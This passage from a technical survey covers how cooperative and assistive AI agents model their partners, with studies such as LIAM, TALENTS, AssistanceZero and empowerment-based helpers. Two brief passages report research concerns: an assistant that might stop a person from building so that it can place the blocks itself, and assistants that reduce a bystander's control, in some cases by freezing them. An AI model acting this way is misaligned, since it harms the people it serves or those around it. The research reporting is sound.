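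The researchers trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the network's hidden state, which is its running memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent spent more time with its partner. It rose most for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, and less for agents that had trained with a single partner. It was lowest for agents that had trained with varied partners but couldn't assign the jobs. An agent that can't give a partner another job has little use for knowing that the partner is slow at serving.

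The agents' behaviour also fits this explanation. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one who had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs. In another experiment, where agents could observe only their own square, those trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

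The probes leave some doubt about what the hidden state contains. An agent that keeps sending a fast server to serve may remember its own orders, and a probe could predict the partner's speed from those. Agents that couldn't give orders would lack this clue. The researchers also tested the probes on new episodes but with the same partners as in training, so the results don't show that a probe would work for a new partner. A swap test would help, and Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment for future work, copying one agent's hidden state into another. The effect also depended on the set-up. When the agent worked faster, it learned to ignore its partner, and when it worked more slowly, it struggled to learn the game.

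These results suggest that a separate module for modelling partners isn't always necessary. A recurrent agent can learn to track a partner from the reward alone if partners vary in a way that affects the reward and the agent can do something about it. The study didn't include an agent with a separate module, so it can't show which design works better. In the PACT experiments, agents with such a module outperformed one that learned from the reward alone.

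A sensible first step is therefore to train a plain recurrent agent and probe its memory. If the information is missing, it may be because it doesn't help with the task, in which case the z from an added encoder wouldn't help the policy either. A separate encoder makes more sense when the reward is too weak or too rare to train the memory, or when there are many recordings of potential partners but few chances to play with them.

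## Giving the embedding to a downstream policy

If an agent ignores who its partner is, its policy is π(a | s). If an encoder supplies an embedding z of the partner, the policy can become π(a | s, z), and the agent can act differently in the same state with different partners. In the simplest design, the policy network takes z as an extra input alongside the state, and reinforcement learning trains it as usual.

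Suppose the helper at the heavy door receives a single number z, the probability that the visitor is going to the archive. With the same numbers as before, its average gain from opening the door is 7z − 3, which is −1.6 when z is 0.2 and 2.6 when z is 0.8. After enough mornings, it can learn from these results to open the door when z is above 0.43, without being told what z means. A learned embedding works the same way, except that it consists of several unlabelled numbers, and the policy has to learn for which combinations of them it should open the door.

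*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) gives an example from Overcooked. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the right-hand pot, where it expects the partner to add another. With a less-trained partner in the same state, it prefers the upper pot, to start the cooking. The paper measures this dependence as the mutual information between the agent's action and the type of partner, with the state held fixed. This would be 0.69 nats for a helper that opens the door for every archive-goer and no kitchen-goer, if the two groups were equally large, and 0 for a helper that ignores z. The measure shows whether the policy uses the information about the partner that a probe can find in z.

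### Acting on a belief or on a guess

An encoder can give the policy its full distribution over the partner's embedding z, or only a single guess. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) studied this choice for an agent in an unfamiliar environment, a problem much like facing an unfamiliar partner. Its policy receives the mean and spread of the distribution. A common alternative is to sample one value of z and act as if it were correct.

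If a visitor has a 30% chance of going to the archive, a helper that samples the destination from this belief opens the door on 30% of mornings. Each opening loses 0.9 on average, so the helper loses an average of 0.27 per morning. A helper that uses the probability itself keeps the door shut and loses nothing. It can also learn when to wait for more evidence.

In one experiment, Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on finding a hidden goal on a grid. VariBAD searched systematically and, from the third episode, matched an agent that knew where the goal was. An agent that guessed squares at random and walked to each in turn often crossed the same ground, and took six episodes to do as well.

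### Keeping the embedding up to date

If the acting agent makes a single decision, it can compute z once from the partner's past. In a longer interaction, it needs to update z as observations arrive, which a recurrent encoder does at every step. Before the first observation, z should describe the whole population. The training data should include short records as well as long ones, so that the encoder learns to work with little evidence.

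Re-encoding the record can go wrong when a partner behaves unlike the agents in the training data. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives this as the reason for a different method, called TALENTS. It first trains an encoder and decoder on recorded games and sorts the resulting vectors into clusters, each of which stands for a strategy. During play, the decoder predicts the partner's next action under each strategy. TALENTS then compares the predictions with what the partner does and updates a weight w for each of the K strategies:

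w′ ∝ w × p(action | strategy)^η

new w = (1 − α)w′ + α/K

The first line is Bayes' rule when η = 1, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. The second line moves a little weight back to every strategy, in case the partner has changed.

The two types of walker at the fork each turn their usual way 90% of the time. After ten left turns in a row, Bayes' rule alone puts the odds at over three billion to one that the agent is a left-goer. If the agent then switches, it has to turn right ten times before the observer considers both types equally likely again. With α = 0.05, the right-goer's weight never falls below 2.5%, and two right turns raise it to about 71%. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the second line failed to adjust and scored lower in the second half.

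TALENTS gives its policy only the strategy with the highest weight. In the heavy door example, a policy given only that strategy would keep the door shut for a visitor with a 45% chance of going to the archive, although opening it is slightly better.

TALENTS also feeds the strategy into the policy in an unusual way, by adding a number to the policy's score for each action before turning the scores into probabilities. Each strategy has its own set of numbers, which stay the same in every state. Adding 1 to an action's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7. This suits the broad actions that TALENTS chooses between, since an agent may well want to do more of one job with a certain partner. It would suit single steps less well, because whether the agent should step north depends on where it is, even with the same partner.

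### Which signals train the encoder

The encoder and the policy can learn together from the reward alone. The encoder then keeps the information that raises the return, but it learns little until the policy starts using the embedding z. Alternatively, researchers can train the encoder first, on recordings of the modelled agents. These recordings don't need to include a helper. Freezing the encoder after this training keeps the meaning of z fixed while the policy learns to use it.

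A third arrangement trains both at the same time but with different losses. The encoder learns to make predictions, and the policy learns to earn reward. Researchers often *block the policy gradient*, which means that the reward changes the policy's weights but not the encoder's. Without the block, the encoder has to serve a combined objective:

expected return + λ × prediction objective

The weight λ needs tuning because doubling every reward would double the reward's influence on the encoder, even though the best behaviour stays the same. Zintgraf and colleagues found that sending the reward signal through the encoder was usually unnecessary. Blocking it made training considerably faster and stopped the two objectives from pushing the encoder's weights in opposite directions. They also trained the policy and the encoder on different data, because the policy's learning algorithm needed recent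 experience, while the encoder could use a larger store of older trajectories.

However, a blocked encoder doesn't learn which details matter to the task. In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), a humanoid robot copied recorded movements using an embedding of each movement. Every type of encoder compared gave smaller errors in joint position and angular velocity when it was trained on the task itself than when it was first trained to reconstruct movements and then frozen. This result may not carry over to a helper, because a robot that copies a movement needs most of its details, whereas a helper may need only one fact about its partner.

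Researchers can also train the encoder with *privileged labels*, meaning information that is available during training but not at deployment. When the partners are simulated, researchers know each partner's goal, skill, observations and actions, and can train the encoder to predict any of these. The encoder doesn't need the labels after training.

### A helper that opens a wall

*Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* compares three training schemes in a 7 × 7 grid world with four goals and an L-shaped wall, all randomly placed. Keurulainen and colleagues first trained four types of agent, each to reach a different goal by the shortest route. The wall had a shortcut in about half of these episodes, so the agents learned to use it when it was there.

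The helper first watches one of these agents take its first four steps in each of four episodes, each with a different layout. It then sees the same agent at the start of a new layout and decides, once, whether to open the shortcut. The agent loses 1 for every step and gains 1 for reaching its goal. The helper receives the same rewards, minus 1 if it opens the shortcut.

Two routes between the same squares always differ by an even number of steps, so a shortcut that helps saves at least two. A helper that knew the goal would therefore open the wall whenever the shortcut made the route shorter. If the helper is unsure of the goal, its decision depends on how probable each goal is. For example, if the shortcut saves four steps on the way to one goal and none for the others, opening the wall is worthwhile when the probability of that goal is above 25%.

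The encoder processes each observed step with a small image network, averages the results within each episode and then across the four episodes, and reduces the final average to an embedding of two numbers. The policy receives this embedding and the new layout. The end-to-end scheme trained the encoder and the policy together on the helper's reward. Another scheme first trained the encoder to predict the agent's next action, then discarded the prediction layer and trained the helper on its reward. The last scheme did the same, but with the agent's true goal, a privileged label, as the encoder's prediction target.

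They ran each version eight times from different random starting points. The mean returns, including the helper's penalty, were:

| Helper | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
| Sees only the new layout | −4.82 |
| Embedding, end to end | −4.66 |
| Embedding, pre-trained on actions | −4.59 |
| Embedding, pre-trained on goals | −4.59 |
| Knows the agent's true goal | −4.48 |
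| Makes the best choice every time | −4.47 |

About half of the possible improvement over always opening the wall required no knowledge of the particular agent. The helper that saw only the layout learned to open the wall when all the goals were on the far side, and to leave it shut when they were all on the agent's side. Its return was 0.35 below the best possible. End-to-end training closed about 46% of that gap (0.16), and either kind of pre-training closed about 66% (0.23).

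The helper that knew the goal came within 0.01 of the best possible return, so the policy could choose well. The rest of the gap must come from what the embedding left out or from the difficulty of learning to use it. End-to-end training also varied more between runs (±0.08) than the pre-trained versions did (±0.04 and ±0.03). With eight runs each, the advantage of pre-training is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

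Predicting actions worked as well as predicting labelled goals, which is encouraging because actions are much easier to record. But these agents differed only in their goals, so a goal was the main thing an encoder could learn about them. If they had also differed in pace or habits, a two-number embedding trained on actions might have encoded those instead of their goals.

### The case for not recovering a reward

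Keurulainen and colleagues chose to model behaviour directly because reward functions can be complex or intractable, which they think is often true of human-like behaviour. They didn't compare their helper with one that used IRL, so their experiment doesn't test this argument.

IRL should also do well in the grid, because there are only four candidate goals, the agents take the shortest route, and the rules of movement are simple. If a wrong goal fit an agent's first four steps in one layout out of four, it would fit all four episodes only once in 256 times. An observer with access to the rules could therefore usually identify the goal and work out whether the shortcut would help. Such a helper would probably do nearly as well as the one that had access to the goal.

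The embedding helper needs neither a list of candidate rewards nor a model of how agents move, but it needs a lot of training. Training ran for 60,000 steps with a batch size of 256, which suggests about 15 million decisions about the wall. Pre-training made learning faster, but even a small fraction of those decisions would be too many for a person to sit through.

In the end-to-end scheme, the embedding grouped the agents by goal, although the helper never saw a goal label. Keurulainen and colleagues describe this as a capability similar to IRL that arises spontaneously. Their plot is better evidence than most because it shows the embedding's two numbers directly, not a compressed version of a longer vector. But each goal belonged to exactly one type of agent, so an encoder that only recognised the four types would produce the same groups. The helper also cannot use the embedding to work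 out what an agent with a new kind of goal would do.

The researchers didn't hold out any type of agent for testing. The helpers' returns are averages over the last 51,200 episodes of training, so the helpers had already trained with all four types, though the layouts were new. The helper also learned from the agent's true rewards, which a program can supply but a person usually can't.

### Separate networks for the partner and the task

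Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks*, made fuller use of privileged labels. Their policy receives a description of the partner with a known meaning, such as its skill level, instead of an unlabelled embedding. A separately trained network with memory predicts this description from the interaction so far. The policy, a simpler network without memory, receives the true description during training and the predicted one in use.

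An agent needs memory to work out what its partner is like, and networks with memory are harder to train. But once the agent knows what its partner is like, the current state is often enough to choose an action. For instance, if a skilled partner is closer to an item, the agent can leave the item to the partner.

They first tried this on a ten-round guessing game. The partner has five actions and picks each with a fixed probability, and the agent tries to name the action picked. A correct guess earns between 1.0 and 0.2, depending on the action named. A wrong guess loses 1.0 for the most valuable action and nothing for the least valuable. If all five actions are equally likely, naming the most valuable one loses 0.6 on average, while naming the least valuable gains 0.04. If the partner picks the most valuable action 60% of the time, naming it gains 0.2 on average.

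The researchers compared their method, which uses separate networks, with RL², a recurrent network that learns the whole task from the reward. Both methods solved the game when partners nearly always repeated one action. When partners mixed their actions more evenly, the separate networks earned more reward than RL², and their results varied less across the five training runs.

Replacing the true description with a prediction is harmless in this game. The expected reward depends only on the probabilities of the partner's actions, so the average of the possible descriptions is enough. The replacement could cause errors if the descriptions were labels such as "skilled" and "novice", because a policy trained only on labels known for certain has not been trained on cases where the partner is 60% likely to be skilled.

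The other experiment did use such labels. Two agents on an 11 × 11 grid had to collect four items and then reach a final goal, as quickly as possible. The partners were fully trained, partly trained or untrained, and the tests used new partners of the same three kinds. The baseline was a single recurrent policy. The mean numbers of steps were:

| Partner | Separate networks | Recurrent policy | Optimal |
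|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 15.9 | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| Intermediate | 22.9 | 25.4 | not given |
| Novice | 28.0 | 31.8 | 26.2 |

The optimum for novices assumes that the agent collects everything itself, though an untrained partner sometimes picks up an item by accident.

The separate networks were faster with every kind of partner, so any trouble with uncertain labels didn't outweigh their advantages. It is less clear why they were faster. Both methods had access to the labels in training, but the recurrent policy used them only to estimate how well it was doing, while the method with separate networks learned to predict them. Testing a recurrent policy that also had to predict the labels would have shown whether using separate networks helped.

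### Inferring a partner from one's own observations

Both of these studies let the acting agent see what its partner does. Often it can't, because the partner is out of sight or the agent doesn't know what the partner can see. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) addresses this with LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling). PACT, the method for teams described above, later used a similar idea.

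LIAM's encoder is a recurrent network that reads only the acting agent's own observations and past actions, and produces a new vector z at every step. In training, a decoder uses z to reconstruct what the partner currently observes and to predict what it does. The loss is

L = (1/H) Σ [(ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p(aₜ | zₜ)]

Here oₜ and aₜ are the partner's observation and action at step t, ôₜ is the reconstructed observation, and H is the number of steps. The policy trains at the same time, with the gradient blocked. After training, the agent keeps the encoder and no longer needs the decoder or the partner's data.

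Double speaker-listener, one of the three test environments, shows how this can work. Two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour. They can send each other messages, and different partners use different codes. The partner's observation includes the acting agent's colour, so the encoder can lower its loss by inferring that colour. When the colour is unknown, the best reconstruction assigns one-third to each of the three equally likely colours, for a squared error of 0.67. Knowing the colour reduces the error to 0.

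In one recorded episode, the reconstruction started with all three values near 0.3. By step 7 the agent, which was red, had wrongly inferred that it was blue and was moving towards the blue landmark. It kept sending messages and observing the partner's reactions, and after the tenth exchange it corrected itself and turned round. On average, the decoder identified both the partner's action and the agent's own colour with over 90% accuracy after ten steps.

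In level-based foraging, two agents collect food on a 20 × 20 grid, and they have to lift some of the food together. The acting agent sees only four squares in each direction. In predator–prey, the acting agent is the prey and has to avoid being caught by two or more of three predators at once. For each environment, the researchers prepared ten fixed policies for the other agents, some written by hand and some trained.

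They compared LIAM with five other methods:

| Method | What the agent uses during play | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Full information (upper baseline) | The partner's observations and actions | The partner's observations and actions |
| LIAM | Its own observations and actions | The partner's observations and actions |
| VariBAD | Its own observations and actions | Its own next observations and rewards |
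| Classifier | Its own observations and actions | Which of the ten policies the partner has |
| Contrastive | Its own observations and actions | Which partner's record matches its own |
| No model (lower baseline) | Its own observations and actions | Nothing; a recurrent policy learns from reward |

In all three environments, LIAM's returns were closer to the upper baseline than to the lower one. LIAM also beat VariBAD, which had the same inputs during play, so the partner's data evidently improved training. The classifier nearly matched LIAM in double speaker-listener, where ten distinct codes made the partners easy to tell apart. When the researchers recombined these partners' messages and movements into 100 policies, the classifier fell much further behind. LIAM doesn't have to identify which of the 100 policies its partner is using, as long as z contains the colour and the partner's likely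 next move.

Papoudakis and colleagues also removed parts of LIAM one at a time in the double speaker-listener environment. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the partner's actions or only the partner's observations. They also fell when the encoder lost access to the agent's own actions, presumably because a partner's reaction is hard to interpret without knowing what message the agent sent. A variational version did worse too, and Papoudakis and colleagues think its penalty on stored information was too strict.

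LIAM can't learn about a partner that has no effect on what the acting agent observes. It also needs the partner's own observations during training, which are easy to record if the partner is a program but not if it is a person. The evaluation used the same partner policies as training, so it doesn't show how well LIAM would work with a new partner.

### When the embedding improves the policy

An embedding can help only if it gives the policy information it couldn't easily get from its other inputs. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, tested this in a foraging game with three kinds of fruit. Each agent wants only some of them and displays a cue, which may be noisy, to which ones. The researchers trained the same agent with and without an embedding like LIAM's. The embedding raised the average return by 5.5% when the cue was clear,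 by 95.2% when it was noisiest, and by 142.6% when there was no cue.

Without the embedding, however, the agent chose its goals from only the current observation. Adding a recurrent encoder gave it memory as well as a partner model, and memory alone might account for much of the gain.

*JaxAHT* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every agent the same recurrent design. It compares LIAM and MeLIBA, a relative of VariBAD, with plain reinforcement learning. Each method has the same training budget, is tried with up to 140 settings and is tested with partners not seen in training. In foraging, the embeddings helped little or not at all. In a small version of the card game Hanabi, both methods did markedly worse than the plain agent. In two Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA did substantially better than the plain agent, and LIAM did better in one of them.

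The paper's explanation is that Overcooked partners take on roles, such as carrying onions or delivering dishes, and the best response changes sharply with the role. In the other games, a recurrent agent may learn all it needs about its partner from the reward, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found. This hypothesis is plausible, but it is drawn from only a few games.

The poor results in Hanabi are harder to explain. *JaxAHT* suggests that the prediction objective may conflict with the aim of earning reward. In Papoudakis and colleagues' original LIAM, the encoder isn't trained on reward, so the two objectives can't conflict there. But z keeps changing while the encoder learns, and the policy may learn the game more slowly because it has to keep adjusting.

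## Deciding what counts as help

Suppose a woman on her way to the archive turns left at a junction every morning, walks to the end of a side corridor and comes back, a detour of eight steps. After a month of recordings, a behaviour model gives the left turn a probability close to 1, and its predictions continue to be correct. The helper can shut a door across the side corridor, at a penalty of 3, and she would then walk straight on.

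If she keeps forgetting that the corridor is a dead end, shutting the door saves her 8, for a total gain of 5. But she may go there for the view from the window. If the view is worth 10 to her, shutting the door leaves her 2 worse off, for a total loss of 5. The helper should therefore shut the door only if a mistake is more likely than not.

The recordings look the same in both cases, so the behaviour model can't provide this probability. Even if the model also predicted her walk with the door shut, the helper would still have to decide which walk is better for her. The main objection to doing without rewards is that predicting what an agent will do doesn't establish what would be good for it.

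The objection holds even for a perfect behaviour model because, as with the locked cupboard, different wishes can lead to the same actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a theorem that whatever a helper does without knowing the reward, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half of the most it could ever lose.

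They compare the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. They propose adding "normative assumptions", judgements about what people want or how they go wrong. They note that people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. For example, most of us would guess that a woman who reaches a dead end and immediately turns round has made a mistake.

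### Supplying the objective

Keurulainen and colleagues trained their wall-opening helper on the assisted agent's own rewards, so they still had to supply a reward function, even though they presented the helper as an alternative to recovering one.

Giving the helper the assisted agent's reward during training but not afterwards works only if somebody knows the rewards of the training agents. The helper also can't tell when a new person measures success differently. If everyone in training wanted to arrive quickly, it will try to shorten a visitor's walk even when the visitor is out for a stroll.

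Another option is to measure help by a shared task score, such as the number of soups delivered in Overcooked. This requires no knowledge of the individual, but it can miss what that person wants. For example, a partner who does all the cooking can raise the score while doing little for a player who wants to learn to cook.

A shared score can also be hard to learn from, because it depends on what both players do. *AssistanceZero*, which trained assistants to help people build houses in Minecraft, tried rewarding one assistant only for its own actions. The paper warns that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

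### Keeping options open

A helper can also aim for something that is useful whatever the person wants. One candidate is *empowerment*, the largest possible mutual information between a person's next few actions and the state they lead to. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Suppose a woman can reach four rooms with the heavy door shut and five with it open. Counting only rooms as states and using natural logarithms, opening the door raises her empowerment from 1.39 to 1.61.

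Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this objective with goal inference on a small grid. Blocks trapped a simulated person, and the helper could move them. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre:

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Mean steps, if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
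| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every possible square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence. The empowerment helper avoided this failure but was slower, because it did not work toward any particular goal. In the building with forty visitors, it would have the same reason to open the heavy door for every visitor, although opening it only for those going to the archive would gain four times as much.

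Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with an automatic copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Adding a rough measure of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. The rest of the reward depended on landing in the right place, so here too the researchers supplied the task's success signal in training. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land.

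*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that a high value of one version of empowerment, based on what the person actually does, guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon and a Boltzmann-rational person who can reach every state. The average is taken over rewards spread evenly across all states, so the result guarantees little to somebody with one particular goal. This version of empowerment is also zero whenever the person's next action is completely predictable, so the woman who always turns left scores zero at the junction whether the side corridor is open or shut.

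The paper tested the method in three Overcooked kitchens with a partner cloned from human behaviour. The method scored 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 for an assistant that acted at random. An assistant that inferred the reward scored 60, 6.0 and 39. Since that is about the same as random in two kitchens and much worse in the third, the comparison is weak evidence about reward inference in general. The paper also points out that people's goals can reduce their options. For example, a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child.

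*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. It uses a language model to find the predictable stretches of human-written code, then trains the assistant to write those and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4, and the threshold for their joint probability is 0.5. The first three have a joint probability of 0.92 and all four have 0.37, so the assistant learns to write the first three.

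In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to the baseline. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted less of the accepted code. The assistant is a behaviour model with very little added. However, the threshold depends only on how predictable the text is, so if programmers regularly make the same mistake, the assistant may learn to suggest it.

### Helping while unsure of the goal

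An *assistance game* makes the helper's uncertainty about the person's reward part of the problem. In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The robot tries to maximise the expected total, so it can gain by waiting for evidence or asking a question. The helper at the heavy door faces a simple game of this kind, where θ is either "archive" or "kitchen".

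The person can also choose actions to inform the robot. In a kitchen example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person waits instead of picking up an ingredient, because picking one up would probably mislead the robot about the recipe. Waiting would waste time for somebody cooking alone, so ordinary IRL, which assumes that people act as if alone, would misinterpret it.

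The robot therefore needs a behaviour model to infer the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If people going to the archive and people going to the kitchen both collect their post first, a step towards the post room doesn't show which destination a person wants. A robot with the wrong model can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. A robot that assumed they already knew the best option, and missed it only through random error, could leave them worse off than having no robot.

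De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, make the helper uncertain about the person's biases as well as the reward. It gives advice, and the person is free to refuse. In their model, a person who has settled on action a switches to the suggested action a′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

where Q is the value that the person assigns to each action. Suppose the helper suggests going straight on at the junction, and β = 1. If the woman had merely forgotten about the dead end, going straight on is better by 8 and she almost certainly accepts. If she wants to see the view, it is worse by 2 and she accepts with probability 0.12. Starting from even odds, one acceptance raises the probability of a mistake to 89%, and one refusal lowers it to well under 1%.

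A refusal is harder to interpret when it has more possible explanations. She would also refuse if she wrongly believed she had to sign in at the end of the corridor. The helper can consider this only if its designers included it in the list of possible biases and gave it a prior probability, and these choices involve the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, De Peuter and Kaski found that the agent earned more with advice than with methods that first learned its reward and then took over. Inferring the agent's biases also worked better than ignoring them.

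*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that a helper unsure which reward function a person has still assumes there is one. If some human values can't be weighed against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there may be no true θ to find. This matters little for a heavy door, where the woman could easily tell us which outcome she prefers, but much more for a decision such as whether to have a child.

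### Building houses in Minecraft

Most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* used a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a person builds a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten types of block (counting air), and the assistant can't see the plan. A correct action gives both of them a reward of 1, and an incorrect one gives them −1.

The researchers first needed simulated people to train the assistant with. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human assistant, and compared several kinds of model:

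| Model of the builder | Log loss on people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Cloned policy | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloned policy plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The algorithm AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations. The hybrid, called piKL, uses the same kind of planning to look for actions that are both rewarding and typical of people. It predicted people's actions almost as well as cloning did and built nearly as fast as they did. The cloned policy was slowed down by small errors that accumulated. When the researchers tested each assistant with all the simulated people, the assistants trained with piKL generally did best and the assistants trained with the reward-only models did worst.

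The assistant also combines the two approaches. Its network uses the history of the game to predict the person's next action and the type of block that belongs in each position. A planner uses the first prediction to simulate what happens next and the second to estimate the reward. The network learns from the true plans during training, which the simulator provides, but in use it has to infer the plan from the person's actions.

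With a cloned partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the partner's building actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO-trained assistant, which had no planner, built 7%. Making the PPO assistant also predict the plan lowered this to 3%, so inferring the goal isn't enough if the policy can't use it well.

The researchers then compared their method with two others based on how language models are trained. One assistant learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan and acted when it was confident. The other also learned to imitate the human assistant. With a piKL partner, the first built 2% of the house and the second 3%, compared with 26% for the assistance-game method. The second assistant had only nine recordings to imitate, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

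Sixteen people built a house alone and with three assistants. They rated the helpfulness of the assistance-game assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator at 1.7 and a human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistance-game assistant often removed the rest.

This system combines behaviour models with reward inference. Cloning made the simulated builder realistic, and the assistant had to predict both the person's actions and the goal. But the researchers gave each participant a plan to build, so it was always clear what counted as a mistake, whereas the woman at the junction has no such plan for the helper to infer.

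### Agents with their own objectives

Researchers who model behaviour directly can reply that most acting agents aren't helpers. A poker program plays to win chips, and it can exploit an opponent's repeated mistake without inferring the opponent's preferences. A forecaster only needs accurate predictions. In a cooperative game such as Overcooked, the acting agent already has the team's score to maximise. Inferring a partner's reward can still improve predictions in unfamiliar situations, as it did in the merging task, but the inferred reward doesn't have to be correct as long as the predictions are accurate.

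This reply is correct about what the acting agent needs to succeed, but the agent's success may come at other people's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one user on a 5 × 5 grid while a bystander pursued its own goals. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained the assistant either to infer the user's goal or to maximise the user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the abilities and the objective, the bystander had less control over its future than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

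The highest figure came from a goal-inferring assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The empowerment assistant produced the lowest figure with the same ability. Yang and colleagues suggest that its calculation already accounted for a bystander moving at random, so the assistant had less reason to freeze one.

They also tried an assistant that valued the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally. It increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had reduced it, but the user earned significantly less. Even if the designers could predict both people perfectly, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

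## Partners unlike those seen in training

An encoder can describe a new partner only in terms of the differences it learned from earlier ones. Suppose it learned from the two types of walker at the fork, who each turn their usual way 90% of the time, and then meets a man who decides by tossing a coin. After 100 visits, the numbers of his left and right turns will typically differ by about eight. Bayes' rule, applied to only the two known types, then gives odds of 9⁸, or 43 million to one, that he belongs to the type he happens to resemble more. Watching him for longer usually makes this overconfidence worse, because the difference tends to grow.

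The forecast now gives a 90% chance that his next turn will be in one direction, when it should give 50%. Its average log loss is 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast that ignores the embedding z. A higher loss with z than without it is the clearest sign that the encoder has wrongly matched a new partner to a familiar type. An encoder that also outputs its uncertainty may give no warning, because here that uncertainty would be close to zero.

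The downstream policy then acts on the mistake. Suppose a caretaker walks down the corridor every morning to check that the heavy door is shut. His first steps look like those of somebody going to the archive, so the helper opens the door and takes a penalty of 3. The caretaker shuts it. The helper sees a man standing at a shut door on the way to the archive, and opens it again. Nobody in training shut the door, so the policy was not trained on this situation, and the helper may keep losing 3 until the caretaker gives up.

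We can find out which part has failed by giving the policy a correct description of the partner, if it can accept one. If the return recovers, the encoder had failed; if it doesn't, the policy has no good response to this partner. We can also plot the prediction loss against time. Forecasts that start well and get worse as the pair interact suggest that the acting agent has led them both into unfamiliar states.

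### Training with a cloned person

A policy without an encoder can fail in a similar way, because it acts as if everyone behaved like its training partners. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why this matters more in cooperation than in competition. In their competitive example, an agent plans for a reward of 3 against a perfect opponent but gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a plan worth 8 if both partners do their part, but gets 1 when its partner doesn't.

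They tested this in five Overcooked kitchens, with 12 to 17 recorded games played by two people in each. They fitted a cloned policy to half of the games and used reinforcement learning to train a robot cook with it. A second clone, fitted to the other half, stood in for a person in the tests. The cooks used for comparison had trained by *self-play* (playing with copies of themselves) or in a population of cooks that trained together. To measure how much a perfect model of the partner would help, the researchers also trained a cook directly with the stand-in.

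The self-play and population cooks scored very well with partners like themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match a simple clone. The cook trained with a clone scored higher than both and came closer to the cook trained with the stand-in. In one kitchen, the self-play cook used only the top pot, so it waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, it acted as if everyone would walk round the kitchen in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

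Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of cook. Overall, the cook trained with a clone earned significantly more than the self-play cook (p = 0.01) and the population cook (p < 0.01). It earned the most in three kitchens and about as much as the better of the other cooks in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, and it did less well where the clone modelled people poorly.

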